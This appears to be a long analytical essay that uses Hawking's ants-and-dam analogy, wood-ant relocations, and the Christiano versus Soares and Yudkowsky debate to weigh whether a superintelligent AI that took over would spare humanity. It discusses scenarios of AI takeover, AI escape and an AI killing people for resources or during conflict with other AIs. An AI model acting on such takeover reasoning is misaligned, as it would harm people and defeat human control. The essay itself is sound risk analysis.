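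People move nests mostly by hand, and the method explains why the Berlin district insisted on spring. The Cairngorms guidance credits the method to the German ant-protection association. In early spring the ants come up from their winter quarters and mass at the top of the mound to warm themselves, which brings the queens within reach. On a cool morning, when the ants are slow, at least three people shovel the mound into sacks or barrels, filling each only halfway so that the ants at the bottom aren't crushed. They dig until they find no more tunnels and pick out the queens by hand. At the new site they empty the containers in order, deepest layer first, and then feed the colony for at least two weeks.

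Saving the queens matters most. A colony of *Formica polyctena* can have up to five thousand, according to Landesforstanstalt Eberswalde, so losing a few hardly matters. *Formica rufa* usually has one, and if the diggers miss her, the colony dies out even if they save every worker. In practice they never do, and the Cairngorms guidance accepts that some ants will stay behind.

The only survival figure for moved nests in that guidance comes from a 2019 study by King and Balfour, who moved five nests of yellow meadow ants one kilometre with a tree spade, a machine that lifts a cone of soil whole. All five were alive and intact 17 months later. This is encouraging, but there is no record of anyone using the machine on wood ants. Five nests is also a very small sample, since a method that kills 45% of nests would still leave all five alive about one time in twenty.

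A survival rate for relocated German wood ant nests is hard to find. The figure of a hundred for Heidekreis is the number of nests moved, and the number still alive three years later would be more useful. Such a count should be possible, since Ameisenschutzwarte Bayern's *Jahresbericht 2023* describes how association members and trained district office staff across Bavaria record wood ant nests and send the data to a central office. The Brandenburg foresters list badly performed relocations among the things that harm ants, which is some reason for caution.

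A much larger programme in Canada requires developers to move animals but not to keep them alive. UBC News' *B.C. is moving millions of frogs for construction* (2026) reports that developers in British Columbia relocated 5.1 million amphibians and reptiles between 2019 and 2022, under 227 permits. The province doesn't require them to find out whether the animals survived. "We have limited evidence whether these efforts work," said Megan Winand, the study's lead author.

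Moving individual nests also does little about the wider effects of construction. The Brandenburg foresters say that building motorways, roads, cycle paths and waterways along forest edges has contributed to the decline of wood ants over recent decades. But Swiss foresters writing in Zürcher Wald (2018) find that forest roads mostly help wood ants, because a gap in the trees lets in the sun their nests need. So a road may help or harm the ants, depending on where it runs and whether building it destroys nests.

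Legal protection has not obviously reversed the decline. Switzerland protected red wood ants in 1966, before any other group of insects, yet *Die Roten Waldameisen* (Wermelinger, Düggelin and colleagues, 2019) reports that their numbers still seem to be falling. In Germany, Nationalpark Hunsrück-Hochwald (2024) says many wood ants are protected because they have declined in recent decades, though its own survey recorded 195 nests in the park. We don't know how many there would be without legal protection, so these trends can't show that it failed.

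### What the ants' protection depends on

The colony in Lichterfelde-Süd was spared because some people value wood ants and the law protects the ants. The developer didn't have to share that opinion. A builder who doesn't care about ants at all will still move a nest if that costs less than the fines, delays and bad publicity from destroying it. In that case, the ants survive even though the third premise of Hawking's story is true.

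It also helps that moving a nest is cheap, since a few people with shovels and sacks can do it in a morning. Rerouting a motorway around every nest would cost far more, and the law would probably be different if that were the only way to save the ants.

The ants had no part in making the ordinance and don't know that it exists. People value them partly because they eat caterpillars, but they would eat just as many if nobody had noticed. If the authorities took wood ants off the list, the ants could do nothing about it.

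This limits the comfort that people can take from the German cases. A superintelligence that nobody could bind by law would be like a developer with no district office to answer to. People might still have protection if other powerful AIs cared about them and could enforce their wishes, or if the superintelligence itself cared a little. (People can also make and enforce laws of their own, as ants can't, but whether those laws would hold against a superintelligence is a separate question.)

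### Would slight concern be enough?

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher formerly at OpenAI, has long disagreed with Soares and Yudkowsky about whether an AI might care a little about people. Soares had argued that an AI with no concern for people would kill them for the resources they use. In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano replied that this leaves out the decisive question of whether the AI would have even a tiny preference about people, one way or the other.

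Christiano guesses that a very powerful AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources by killing everyone. Most of that gain would come from industrialising faster. Industrialising as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat, and he thinks that keeping the Earth liveable would delay the AI by something more like a month than a year. The AI would lose very little in a month compared with everything it could reach afterwards.

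Suppose that sparing people would take a fraction *c* of the AI's resources, and that the AI would give up at most a fraction *k* to spare them. It then spares them whenever *k* is greater than *c*. The builder who flooded the valley mildly preferred that the ants live, but *c* was large and the builder's *k* was smaller. Christiano claims that *c* would be so small for humanity that almost any *k* above zero would exceed it.

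He then argues that a *k* of that size is a modest requirement. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on preserving the environment, on avoiding the deaths of strangers they mostly don't care about, and even on respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. An AI could develop a similar preference about the civilisation that created it in many ways, because preferences form messily and probably don't end up perfectly simple. Elsewhere, Christiano has pointed out that humans, our only example of highly intelligent minds, care a little about weaker creatures. AI systems learn from human writing, and their developers train them to behave kindly, so he sees no good reason to be confident that their concern would be a million times smaller than ours.

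Germany is a fairly good example of what he has in mind. The country, considered as a single agent, is nearly indifferent to ants. It builds motorways and car factories, and it poisons ants in car parks. But a small part of it cares about wood ants, and often manages to save their nests because doing so is cheap.

Soares and Yudkowsky have two replies, and the second is stronger. The first is that an AI may not care about people at all. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, part of the online supplement to their book, they write that most possible minds would not value the flourishing of minds unlike their own. Yudkowsky attributes human kindness to a long series of accidents. For instance, our ancestors had to trade favours and understood other people by imagining themselves in their place. A machine that became intelligent by another route would have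 no particular reason to be kind. Soares therefore thinks that getting an AI to care about people even a tiny bit, and to keep caring as it becomes more capable and reflects on its goals, is almost as hard as solving alignment altogether.

Christiano is not persuaded by the accidents. He argues that if many separate features of human history each made people a little kinder, other minds will probably have had some such features too, so a longer list makes kindness look less like a fluke. This seems right, but it suggests only that an AI would quite possibly care about us, not that it almost certainly would. Christiano himself says the chance of an AI not caring could be as high as 50%.

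In their other reply, they grant that the AI has some concern and question what that concern is for. Soares told Christiano that he thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about "something kinda like humans", but he doubts that this would keep actual humans alive. He suggests that people who decide to preserve nature might well end up changing it deeply, for example by removing the suffering of wild animals or adjusting the landscape to their own taste. An AI that liked people in the same way might use its trillionth to replace them with a version it liked better, and the original humans would still be dead.

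In a 2023 parable by Soares, reprinted in the supplement, an AI burns humanity and the rest of the biosphere for fuel, then fills galaxy after galaxy with puppet shows in which "vaguely human-shaped mockeries" perform strange dances. The shows satisfy drives that the AI picked up in training. Those drives had something to do with people, and in a weaker system they might have looked like affection. But once the AI could build whatever satisfied them best, it built puppets rather than people.

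So Christiano's condition that *k* exceed *c* is not quite enough, because the concern also has to be for the right thing. The two sides disagree less about the size of the concern than their tone suggests, and much of their remaining disagreement is about what the concern is for. Christiano would say that people care a little about what a cow itself wants, and don't just want to own the best possible cow-shaped object. Soares doubts this. He thinks that even kind people who met a young alien civilisation would try to improve it instead of giving it what it asked for.

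The ant cases give some support to both Christiano and Soares. Small concern and a low price do save nests, as Christiano would expect. But German law protects wood ants as a species and because they help the forest, and nobody considers what a colony would like. The frogs of British Columbia are a better example for Soares, because a rule that began with concern for animals is satisfied once somebody has moved them. Neither case is nearly as extreme as the puppet shows, though. Nobody has suggested replacing the colony at Karower Kreuz with something more ant-like, and the people who move ants want them alive, even if they are careless about checking that they survive.

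Slight concern may also fail when an AI is in a hurry, a possibility Christiano takes more seriously than the indifference that Soares began with. A nest found at Lichterfelde-Süd in April would have taken a morning to deal with, but the same nest in July threatened to make the developer miss a clearing season. An AI at war with another AI would be in a much greater hurry, since a lead of a few days could decide which of them got most of the resources. It might then kill people it would happily have spared in peacetime. Christiano considers this the most likely way for humanity to die after an AI takeover.

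Soares points out that people who had built one superintelligence could build a second, which gives the first a reason to get rid of them that builders don't have with ants. Christiano replies that a very powerful AI could guard against this with far less than a trillionth of its resources, and another commenter adds that it could assign several superintelligent police officers to every human. But an AI only just strong enough to take over might find killing people much easier than guarding them. For these reasons, and despite his argument about tiny preferences, Christiano puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at around 50%.

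## Why ants survive beside people, and whether people would survive beside AI

The German rescues concern single nests, but ants as a whole don't need rescuing, and a common objection to the analogy rests on this. People are far more capable than ants, yet they have never exterminated them, and in most places have never tried. If AI treated people the same way, it might destroy some towns, as people destroy anthills when they fill a reservoir, but humanity would survive.

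Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist known for his work on neural networks, made this objection in an interview, BCG's *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. He argued that most beings are interested mainly in those similar to themselves, so politicians follow other politicians and frogs follow other frogs. He therefore expects superintelligent AIs to be interested in each other more than in humans or ants. He said, in effect, that being smarter than the ants doesn't mean "you are going to kill them", since all the ants on Earth still weigh about as much as all the people.

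The first half of this answer is close to Hawking's own premise, because an engineer who takes no interest in ants is the sort who would flood an anthill. Any reassurance has to come from the second half, about how ants have fared.

The objection doesn't affect the analogy's use as an illustration, but it counts against using it as evidence, at least for anyone who predicts extinction, as Bensinger and colleagues do. Taken at face value, the history of ants and people gives us reason to expect only local losses.

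### Twenty quadrillion ants

The best estimate of the number of ants, from *The abundance, biomass, and distribution of ants on Earth* (Schultheiss and colleagues, 2022), is 19.8 quadrillion, give or take 5 quadrillion (a quadrillion is a million billion). *Improving estimates of global ant biomass and abundance* (Fayle and Klimes, 2022) puts that at about 2.5 million ants for every living person. The first published figure appeared in a children's book of animal facts. Most estimates before 2022 took a rough guess at the number of insects in the world and assumed that a fixed share of them were ants.

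Schultheiss and colleagues instead started from 489 studies in which somebody had counted ants, and built up the total in three steps:

1. For each type of landscape, such as savanna or tropical forest, they took the average number of ants in a square metre of leaf litter and multiplied it by the area that landscape covers. This gave about 3 quadrillion ants on the ground.
2. They added ants in the treetops, using 24 studies in which researchers fogged the canopy with insecticide and counted what fell. The total was then roughly 4.4 quadrillion.
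3. Most ants stay at home. They assumed that only 22% of a colony goes out to forage, and divided by 0.22.

The last step multiplies the total by about four and a half, so nearly four-fifths of the estimate consists of ants that nobody sampled. Fayle and Klimes think the total is probably too low, because it leaves out ants that live underground. A survey that included the soil found about 1,000 ants per square metre in tropical forest, compared with the 28 to 58 that Schultheiss and colleagues used. But researchers probably prefer to sample undisturbed land, and people have altered 55% of the world's ice-free land, which would make the estimate too high, though neither correction would make ants scarce.

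Schmidhuber was wrong about the weight, though. At 0.62 milligrams of carbon per ant, ants contain about 12 million tonnes of carbon in total, a fifth of the figure for people. A wider census supports this. *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods* (Rosenberg, Bar-On and colleagues, 2023) estimates that insects and their relatives in the soil have a dry weight of 200 million tonnes, and that ants make up about a tenth of it. About half of the ants' dry weight is carbon, or 10 million tonnes. Schmidhuber's argument doesn't depend on the error, because ants are still abundant at a fifth of humanity's weight.

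### The ants that are disappearing

A total this large can hide many losses. On Fiji, the entomologists Cong Liu, Evan Economo and their colleagues looked for them in the DNA of museum specimens, because population growth and decline leave traces in a species' genes. They sequenced more than 4,100 specimens from 144 species, according to Mongabay's *Novel DNA research shows massive native ant decline over hundreds of years* (2026). Their paper, *Genomic signatures indicate biodiversity loss in an endemic island ant fauna* (2025), reports that 79% of the species found only in Fiji are in decline. The decline began after people arrived about 3,000 years ago and sped up in the past 300.

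Ants that reached Fiji recently are spreading. The University of Maryland's *New Study Shows Island Ant Communities in Sharp Decline* explains that the few native species that aren't declining tend to be those that tolerate farmland and towns. The researchers can't identify the exact cause of the native ants' decline, but Economo thinks the introduced ants are probably part of it.

*Challenges and a call to action for protecting European red wood ants* (Balzani, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2022) reports growing evidence of local declines and extinctions in Europe. AntWiki's *IUCN Red List vulnerable species* lists 129 ant species that the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) rates as vulnerable.

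People may well have wiped out some ant species without noticing. A confirmed case in modern times is hard to find, but hardly anyone is checking. IUCN (2024) reports that its ant group had 14 members in 2023 and had assessed, or was reviewing, 29 species. About 14,260 living species have names, and the true number may be up to three times higher, according to Senckenberg's *Ants Worldwide*. At 29 a year, assessing the named species alone would take almost 500 years. Crocker (2026) writes in *Ecological dark matter* that insect numbers are falling wherever anyone looks, but that most insect life is in places nobody monitors.

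Ants are thousands of species and humanity is only one, so the fair comparison is with the prospects of a single ant species, and the typical one is not the ant in the kitchen. In *Distribution Pattern of Ants in Huanglianshan National Nature Reserve From Yunnan, China*, Li, Zeng and colleagues found that most ant species in the reserve have small populations and live only within a narrow band of altitude. If an AI treated humanity as people have treated a randomly chosen Fijian ant species, humanity would probably be in decline.

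### What keeps ants going

Ants are safe partly because they are small. A colony can live under a paving stone, and finding every colony of even one species is very hard. From 1957 the United States government tried to eradicate imported fire ants from the South, largely by dropping insecticide from aircraft, but the ants spread anyway. They now threaten other ants. Daniel (2026) explains in *Invading armies, subterfuge and conquest* that the effects are widely felt when invaders displace local ants, which spread seeds, turn the soil and feed other animals. Ants have survived partly because people don't want to kill them all, and partly because people can't. A superintelligence might be able to kill all people, since they are large and their cities are visible from orbit.

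Ants also replace their losses quickly. Most ants are sterile workers that support a few breeders (Parr 2022, *The response of ants to climate change*), so a colony can lose many workers and recover if a queen survives. People usually have one child at a time, and the child takes well over a decade to grow up.

Having many species also helps ants survive. When a forest is cleared, its specialists disappear and ants that like open ground move in. Parker and Kronauer, in *How ants shape biodiversity*, trace ants back to amber from 99 million years ago, so ants lived through the catastrophe that killed most of the dinosaurs. Humans are a single species, with no sister species to carry on if they die out.

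Finally, ants live in places where people don't want to live, such as topsoil and leaf litter, and in places people make, such as lawns and pavements. The places people make are not especially good habitat. Schultheiss and colleagues found that traps in urban green spaces caught about a sixth as many ants as traps in savannas. But many ants still live there, and nobody has to intend for them to.

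People do have one advantage over any single species of ant, which is that they can live almost anywhere. The same species herds reindeer in the Arctic and camels in the Sahara. It manages this with clothing, fuel and food grown elsewhere, however, and it still needs breathable air and tolerable heat. When the air is so hot and humid that a wet thermometer reads 35°C, sweating no longer cools the body, and even a healthy person resting in the shade will die within hours. (Ants aren't immune to heat either, and Parr expects warming to harm many tropical species.)

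Other mammals are probably a better guide than ants to how a large, slow-breeding animal fares beside a more capable one. Christmas Island, in the Indian Ocean, has lost four of its five native mammals. *Slender-billed curlew*, an article about newly declared extinctions, lists introduced diseases, cats and the invasive yellow crazy ant among the causes. Some of the animals people brought to the island, including the ant, did better there than the Christmas Island shrew, which nobody had set out to kill.

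Another reason ants survive, and perhaps the most important, is that people need much of what ants need. Anything that removed the oxygen, blocked the sunlight or heated the planet by 50°C would kill the ants, but it would kill people first. Human self-interest therefore protects ants from the worst things that human industry could do, even if nobody thinks about them. A machine that doesn't breathe or eat would not have this reason to avoid such changes.

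### Would the machines simply leave?

The same fact could also support the opposite conclusion, since machines that don't need air or food may not need Earth. Solar panels get more light in space than on the ground, and nothing rusts there. Even on Earth, a desert might suit a machine better than farmland.

Schmidhuber has argued for years that AIs will go where the resources are. In Axios' *Computers to be smarter than man by 2050, says AI expert* (2017), he says they "will see little point in getting stuck to our bit of the biosphere" and will colonise the Milky Way within a couple of million years. On this view, people and AI would compete even less than people and ants do, because they would hardly share an environment.

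One difficulty is that the first superintelligence will be on Earth, along with every factory, mine and power station it could use. If the machines spend their first few decades building rockets and solar panels here as fast as they can, what happens in a couple of million years won't help people.

An AI could also expand into space without leaving Earth, just as Europeans settled in America without leaving Europe empty. Soares argues that an AI could mine the asteroids and use the Earth as well, and the same reasoning applies to the rest of space. He and Yudkowsky think an AI would most likely consume the Earth in pursuit of some other end, as they explain in *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

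Machines that moved into space could also still take the sunlight people need. *On Eating the Sun* points out that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years of Earth, and calls it the most "nutritious" thing nearby for anyone who wants to build computers. Schmidhuber seems to agree. In TelecomTV's *Moonshot*, he notes that Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light and that the rest escapes. "It's not going to stay like that," he says. He means the light that misses Earth, but an AI collecting all of that would have to decide whether to leave Earth its share.

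### Waste heat

Machines that stay on Earth could kill people without taking anything from them, because nearly all the energy a machine uses becomes heat. Earth gets rid of heat by radiating it into space, at a rate that rises with the fourth power of its temperature. It absorbs about 120,000 trillion watts of sunlight. People use about 20 trillion watts, or one part in 6,000 of that, which is too little to warm the planet much.

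Suppose that machines add heat equal to a fraction *f* of the absorbed sunlight. Earth's average surface temperature is about 288 kelvins (15°C), and it would rise by roughly

288 × ((1 + *f*)^(1/4) − 1).

| Added heat, as a share of absorbed sunlight | Multiple of today's energy use | Warming |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60 | 0.7°C |
| 10% | 600 | 7°C |
| 20% | 1,200 | 13°C |
| 100% | 6,000 | 54°C |

These figures are probably too low, because they ignore feedbacks such as the extra water vapour in warmer air. The climate scientists Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber calculated in 2010 that about 7°C of warming would start to make some regions too hot and humid to survive in, and that 11 or 12°C would do the same to most places where people now live. So an industry about a thousand times the size of today's could be lethal through heat alone.

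At 2% growth a year, a thousandfold increase in energy use would take about 350 years. If machines could build more machines and double their energy use every year, it would take ten years. The calculation assumes that the energy is new to Earth, such as energy from nuclear fusion or energy beamed down from orbit. Ordinary solar panels on the ground add much less heat, since most of the sunlight they use would have warmed the planet anyway.

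The heat also gives some support to Schmidhuber. Machines work better when cool, so an AI that used far more energy than this would have to put most of its equipment in space. But it would move when the heat became a problem for the machines. Computer chips can run at temperatures that would kill a person, so the heat could become a problem for people long before the AI moved.

### Seventy-seven dollars of sunlight

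If the machines did move most of their industry into space, they would give up very little by leaving Earth its sunlight, and many people find it hard to believe that a superintelligence wouldn't do so. Yudkowsky replied to this view in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024). He was answering "effective accelerationists", who want AI to advance as fast as possible and often claim that superintelligences will leave Earth alone because the solar system is so big.

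Yudkowsky imagines an AI that surrounds the Sun with a Dyson shell, a layer of solar collectors that catches all of its light. Sparing Earth would mean leaving a hole. Seen from the Sun, Earth is a disc of radius *R* at a distance *d*, and the light at that distance has spread over a whole sphere, so Earth's share is

π*R*² ÷ 4π*d*² = *R*² ÷ 4*d*².

With *R* at 6.4 million metres and *d* at 150 billion metres, the share is about 4.5 parts in ten billion. Yudkowsky compares this with the fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, which he puts at $170 billion. The same share of that fortune is about $77. Arnault could easily spare it, but he won't send it to you just because you point this out.

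The $77 is a minimum. Because the Sun appears in our sky as a disc rather than a point, a hole in a shell at Mercury's distance would have to be about 860,000 kilometres across for the whole Sun to be visible from Earth. That hole would let out about one part in 73,000 of the Sun's light, still little more than a thousandth of one percent and equivalent to $2.3 million of Arnault's money. The AI could reduce the loss by putting more collectors further out to catch the light that missed Earth.

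Yudkowsky intends the comparison to show only that an agent, however rich, won't give up even a small amount for a goal it doesn't have. Arnault could spend $77 on an expensive cookie, but he would do so only if he wanted to. The point seems right for an AI that is completely indifferent to people, as the third premise of Hawking's story assumes. The hole would leave the AI with slightly less energy and give it nothing it values in return.

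An AI might be satisfied with less than the whole Sun, like the builder whose turbines could use only 40 hectares of water. Yudkowsky gives two reasons to doubt this. First, if OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with one small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would count it as a failure and build another. Second, an AI with many different goals probably has at least one that a little more energy would always help, and one such goal is enough to make it want more. Both arguments are about what is likely, and the first also depends on companies being able to keep building new AIs after one has become superintelligent, which is not obvious.

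Readers objected to the choice of Arnault. A commenter on *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* pointed out that he has given large sums to charity, so it would have been correct to predict that such a rich man would spare a little for the less fortunate. Another put his giving at around $100 million, more than a million times $77. An earlier version of the argument used Bill Gates and addressed this objection by saying that he gives away a great deal of money, but for his own purposes, and still won't send any to you. That version was better because it allows that the rich can be generous and focuses on whether their generosity extends to you.

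Another reply is that people already have the sunlight, so they would be asking the AI not to take it rather than to give them something. Most of us think it much worse to take $77 from a stranger than to refuse to give him $77, and Arnault presumably agrees. But the difference matters only to someone who gives weight to the stranger's claim or fears being punished. An indifferent AI would give up the same energy by leaving the hole for sunlight, whether people call that giving or not taking.

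One commenter suggested a reason why even an indifferent AI might spare humanity. The AI can't be sure that it is alone in the universe, and any other superintelligences it meets may want to know how it treated its creators. Sparing humanity would be an easy way to show them that it can be trusted. This argument works only if the other superintelligences care about such evidence and can check it. They might also conclude that an AI that spares the helpless is no more likely to keep a bargain with an equal.

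The best reply combines the size of the solar system with the possibility that an AI would care about people slightly, which Christiano defends. These two arguments support each other, so using both is different from what Yudkowsky complains about, which is that people switch to another hopeful argument when he refutes one, and then switch back. An AI confined to Earth would have to give up most of what it had to leave the planet as it is, and slight concern would not be enough for that. An AI with the whole Sun would have to give up only about one two-billionth of its sunlight, so a much weaker concern might be enough.

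Yudkowsky answers that an AI that wanted to keep people alive wouldn't need a large solar system. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so all of humanity needs about 800 billion watts, or roughly one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that falls on Earth. The arithmetic is correct, but it counts only the energy needed to keep bodies running. An AI that provided only that much could leave people no farms, forests or open sky, all of which the $77 pays for.

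## Whether AI could stand as far above people as people above ants

It isn't obvious that anything could be as far above people as people are above ants, or even that the comparison makes sense. Yet both sides of the argument about sunlight take for granted a machine that could wrap the Sun in solar collectors, which is far beyond human engineering. Hawking makes a similar assumption in his story, where the ants have no way to stop the dam.

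### The ladder

Hawking argued on Reddit that something can clearly be more intelligent than whatever it came from, since people evolved to be smarter than their ape-like ancestors and Einstein was smarter than his parents. If the same happens with AI, he said, machines could exceed our intelligence by more than we exceed that of snails. Quartz's *Robots aren’t just taking our jobs, they’re making society more unequal* prints this answer just above his answer about the anthill.

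The remark relies on a picture of minds as a ladder, like Urban's staircase, with room for machines above people. Magnus Vinding's critical 2020 essay *Chimps, Humans, and AI* describes a version with numerical scores. In this version, rats score 30, chimps 60, "the village idiot" 90, the average human 98 and Einstein 100, and a future AI might score hundreds of points more.

For an AI to be as far above us as we are above ants, distances on the scale must be meaningful, so that we can compare the gap between ants and humans with the gap between humans and the machine. Putting minds in order isn't enough, just as house numbers show the order of houses but not necessarily how far apart they are. There also has to be room above us on the scale. The rat's 30 doesn't come from any test that rats and Einstein could both take, even though it looks like a measurement.

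### A step people have already taken

Vinding objects to the size of the gap that the analogy assumes between AI and people. He accepts that people beat chimps at many mental tasks, though chimps have better working memory and can win at some video games. He thinks the most important differences are that people have symbolic language and cumulative technology, which chimps lack entirely. Symbolic language lets people represent complicated ideas and pass them on, and technology accumulates as each generation improves on the tools of the last.

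He calls these zero-to-one differences. A chimp has no physics, whereas people can predict the motion of the planets very accurately. A superintelligence could make the predictions slightly more accurate, but it couldn't repeat the move from no physics to some. The same goes for biology, where people have worked out evolution by natural selection, and for energy, where they have gone from using only what they digest to harvesting hundreds of quintillions of joules a year. An AI could harvest more, but people already harvest more almost every year without becoming a new kind of creature.

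If this is right, a superintelligence wouldn't be incomprehensible to us in the way we are to an ant. Vinding quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who argues that goldfish fail to understand people because goldfish can't understand anything abstract. People can, so Hanson thinks they can work out a good deal about minds much more capable than their own. The writer Ramez Naam makes the same point about a computer built around a star. He can't say what it would think about, but he can calculate how much computing it could do over the star's lifetime.

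This seems correct but incomplete. The calculations about waste heat and Earth's share of sunlight are examples, since in both people use ordinary physics to set limits on machines nobody has built. Ants make no such estimates about the reservoirs people build.

It is harder to show that no further step from zero to one remains. A chimp capable of argument could have compared itself with an ant and concluded that the last major step, from reflexes to tools and politics, had already been taken. It would have been wrong, but unable to describe what it was missing. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer argues that some concepts may be beyond people in the same way. This doesn't show that such concepts exist, but our failure to think of any is only weak evidence that they don't.

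Vinding's own account raises a second difficulty. He stresses that both leaps were mostly cultural and happened long after our ancestors split from those of chimps. The first humans presumably had about the same potential to learn mathematics as we do, but nobody was there to teach them. So a modern state is vastly more powerful than a band of early humans, though its people have much the same brains. A huge practical gap can evidently come from more accumulated knowledge and better tools, without a new kind of mind.

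Vinding instead concludes from the history that one clever machine in a laboratory is unlikely to leap ahead of everyone by itself, because human ability grew out of many brains exchanging ideas over thousands of years. That is a reasonable argument against a sudden leap by a single machine, but a weaker one against a leap by millions of copies that exchange ideas with one another. Vinding adds that none of this justifies complacency.

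He also looks at chess, where distances do mean something. The Elo rating system is built so that a gap in points predicts the result of a game. A player rated D points below an opponent can expect to score

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(D/400))

points per game, with a draw counting as half. An early beginner has a rating of about 300. Magnus Carlsen's 2,882 is the highest any person has reached, and estimates put perfect play at around 3,600. So the distance from a beginner to the best human is about 2,600 points, and from the best human to perfection only about 700. The ladder squeezes all of humanity into ten points near the middle and leaves most of the room above Einstein, which is the reverse of what Vinding finds in chess. History points the same way. Computers took more than four decades, and about a million times more computing power, to get from beating novices to beating the world champion.

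Vinding acknowledges that chess is only one game. It also has a built-in ceiling, because a strong enough player can probably hold a draw against anyone, and engineering and war have no obvious equivalent. But under the Elo formula, a gap of 718 points gives Carlsen an expected score of about 1.6%, or roughly three draws in a hundred games and no wins. A gap that is small compared with the range of human ability can therefore still mean that the weaker side loses almost every game.

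### Can people learn anything a machine can know?

Other critics of the ladder go further than Vinding and say it has no rung above people. They argue that people are general learners, who can work through a concept too big to hold in the head all at once by writing parts of it down, using a computer, and taking as long as necessary. A person with enough paper can also carry out the steps of any computation a machine can perform. An ant's nervous system might also count as a general computer in some minimal sense, but nobody can teach an ant to use it as one. These critics conclude that people differ from ants in kind, and that because people can already learn anything, a better mind could only learn the same things faster.

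One problem is that general learning seems to come in degrees. Most people could not rediscover quantum mechanics even with a laptop and eternal youth. Perhaps they would still count as general learners because they could follow it with enough help, but then it matters how much help they need and who gives it. If people vary in this, the argument needs a reason why the variation should stop at the best human learners.

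A person can also follow every step of a proof without understanding it. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow recalls that as a new graduate student in 1985 he spent many hours decoding a handwritten proof by Johan Håstad, until he felt he had checked every step. When his adviser asked him for the intuition behind it, he had none. He properly understood the result only years later, when he helped write a different proof.

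The most serious problem with the general-learner argument is time. Kevin Kelly (2017), who also rejects the ladder, points out in *The AI Cargo Cult* that all general computers are equivalent only if they have unlimited time and memory, which no real computer has. Kelly was arguing against the idea that silicon could reproduce human thought, but his point applies equally to the general learner. A single AI chip does roughly a million billion arithmetic operations a second. A person doing one operation a second without sleeping would need about 32 million years to repeat one second of the chip's work. The person might be able to finish in principle, but far too late to respond to anything the AI did.

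### More than one scale

Kelly mainly objects to ranking minds at all. He asks the reader to rank eight animals by intelligence, among them a parrot, an octopus and a blue whale, and says that scientists have found no such ranking. By his account, a squirrel can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which most people could not do. On this view, intelligence is many abilities that vary separately, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. Kelly also asks what evidence there is that the limit of intelligence lies far above us, or above us at all.

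He predicted that machines would exceed people in many dimensions but that "no one entity will do all we do better". He compared this to physical strength. Machines as a class run faster, lift more and cut more precisely than people, but no single machine beats an average person at everything he or she does.

The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Schwitzgebel give a more careful version in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026). They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are many possible goals and environments, so any overall score depends on how each is weighted, and they see no non-arbitrary way to choose the weights.

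Suppose a person scores 3 out of 10 at proving theorems and 9 at running a household, and a machine scores 9 and 4. The machine is ahead on average, 6.5 to 6, if the two abilities count equally, but the person is ahead, 7.5 to 5.25, if running a household counts three times as much, and neither ranking is the correct one.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call the human pattern of strengths and weaknesses "familiar intelligence". They expect AI to have "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman insight with errors that hardly any human would make, sometimes in the same domain. An image classifier that identifies thousands of objects correctly may still mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. They don't think such a mistake shows that the classifier is stupid, any more than an optical illusion shows that people are. They conclude that neither one silly failure nor one brilliant success shows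 whether a system has general intelligence.

One reply is that human abilities tend to correlate. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, once debated the psychologist Steven Pinker, who firmly denied that "superintelligence" is a coherent idea. The writer Sarah Constantin answered that Pinker himself defends the statistical evidence for a general factor in human intelligence, which accounts for much of the variation in people's scores on nearly every intelligence test. But the correlation among human abilities is a poor guide to machines. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that language models can score above the human average on IQ tests without having the other abilities that such a score would suggest in a person.

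A better reply is that superintelligence doesn't need a single scale. Anything better than people at everything would rank above them however the abilities were weighted. A superintelligence comes close to that by definition, so it would outrank people on any sensible weighting, though nobody could say by how much. The critics have weakened claims about the size of the gap, such as "more than ours exceeds that of snails", because there is probably no such quantity.

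Chilson and Schwitzgebel think machines are much more likely to surpass people at some things and fall short at others than to surpass them at practically everything. They think people will keep some advantages for as long as machines are built differently from them.

### What decides a conflict

People aren't better than ants at everything either. An ant can follow a scent trail that no person could smell, and a colony can find its way around a building site in the dark. The ants in the valley are better than the engineer at some things and worse at others, but none of their strengths lets them stop the dam.

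Kelly, Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right that no weighting of abilities is correct in general. The most important reply to them is that in a particular conflict, such as two parties wanting the same valley, only the abilities that determine who gets it matter. An AI that was hopeless at folding laundry and reading faces could still win a conflict decided by computer security and control of factories.

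The winner also doesn't need ideas that the loser can't grasp. A medieval lord could have learned how gunpowder works in an afternoon, but that wouldn't have helped him if the cannon were already outside his walls. China moved more than a million people to make way for the reservoir behind the Three Gorges Dam. They knew what a dam was, and there is no reason to think they were less intelligent than its builders. The government resettled them rather than drowning them because of the weight it gave to their lives, not because of how intelligent they were. The fourth step in Hawking's story requires only that the weaker party can't stop the plan.

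Defenders of the analogy can therefore drop the claim that AI would have a new kind of thought and rely on advantages that computers clearly have. An AI that thinks at a hundred times human speed does a century of thinking in a year. A thousand copies do a thousand times as much, though they will repeat some of one another's work. Raising and training an engineer takes about twenty years, while copying an AI's files takes much less time. A machine with a large enough memory could also combine chemistry, law, logistics and programming in one plan, which would take a group of people. These are all differences of degree, but they can still be large.

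Kelly answers part of this by criticizing "thinkism", his name for the belief that only a shortage of intelligence holds back progress. Cells grow at their own pace, so an experiment on ageing takes years however clever the experimenter is, and physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still need a collider. Thinking faster is therefore of limited use where physical processes are the slow part. This limit helps people less in a conflict over things that already exist, such as computers, money and factories, and not at all in mathematics, which doesn't have to wait for physical processes.

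### Proofs from unreleased models

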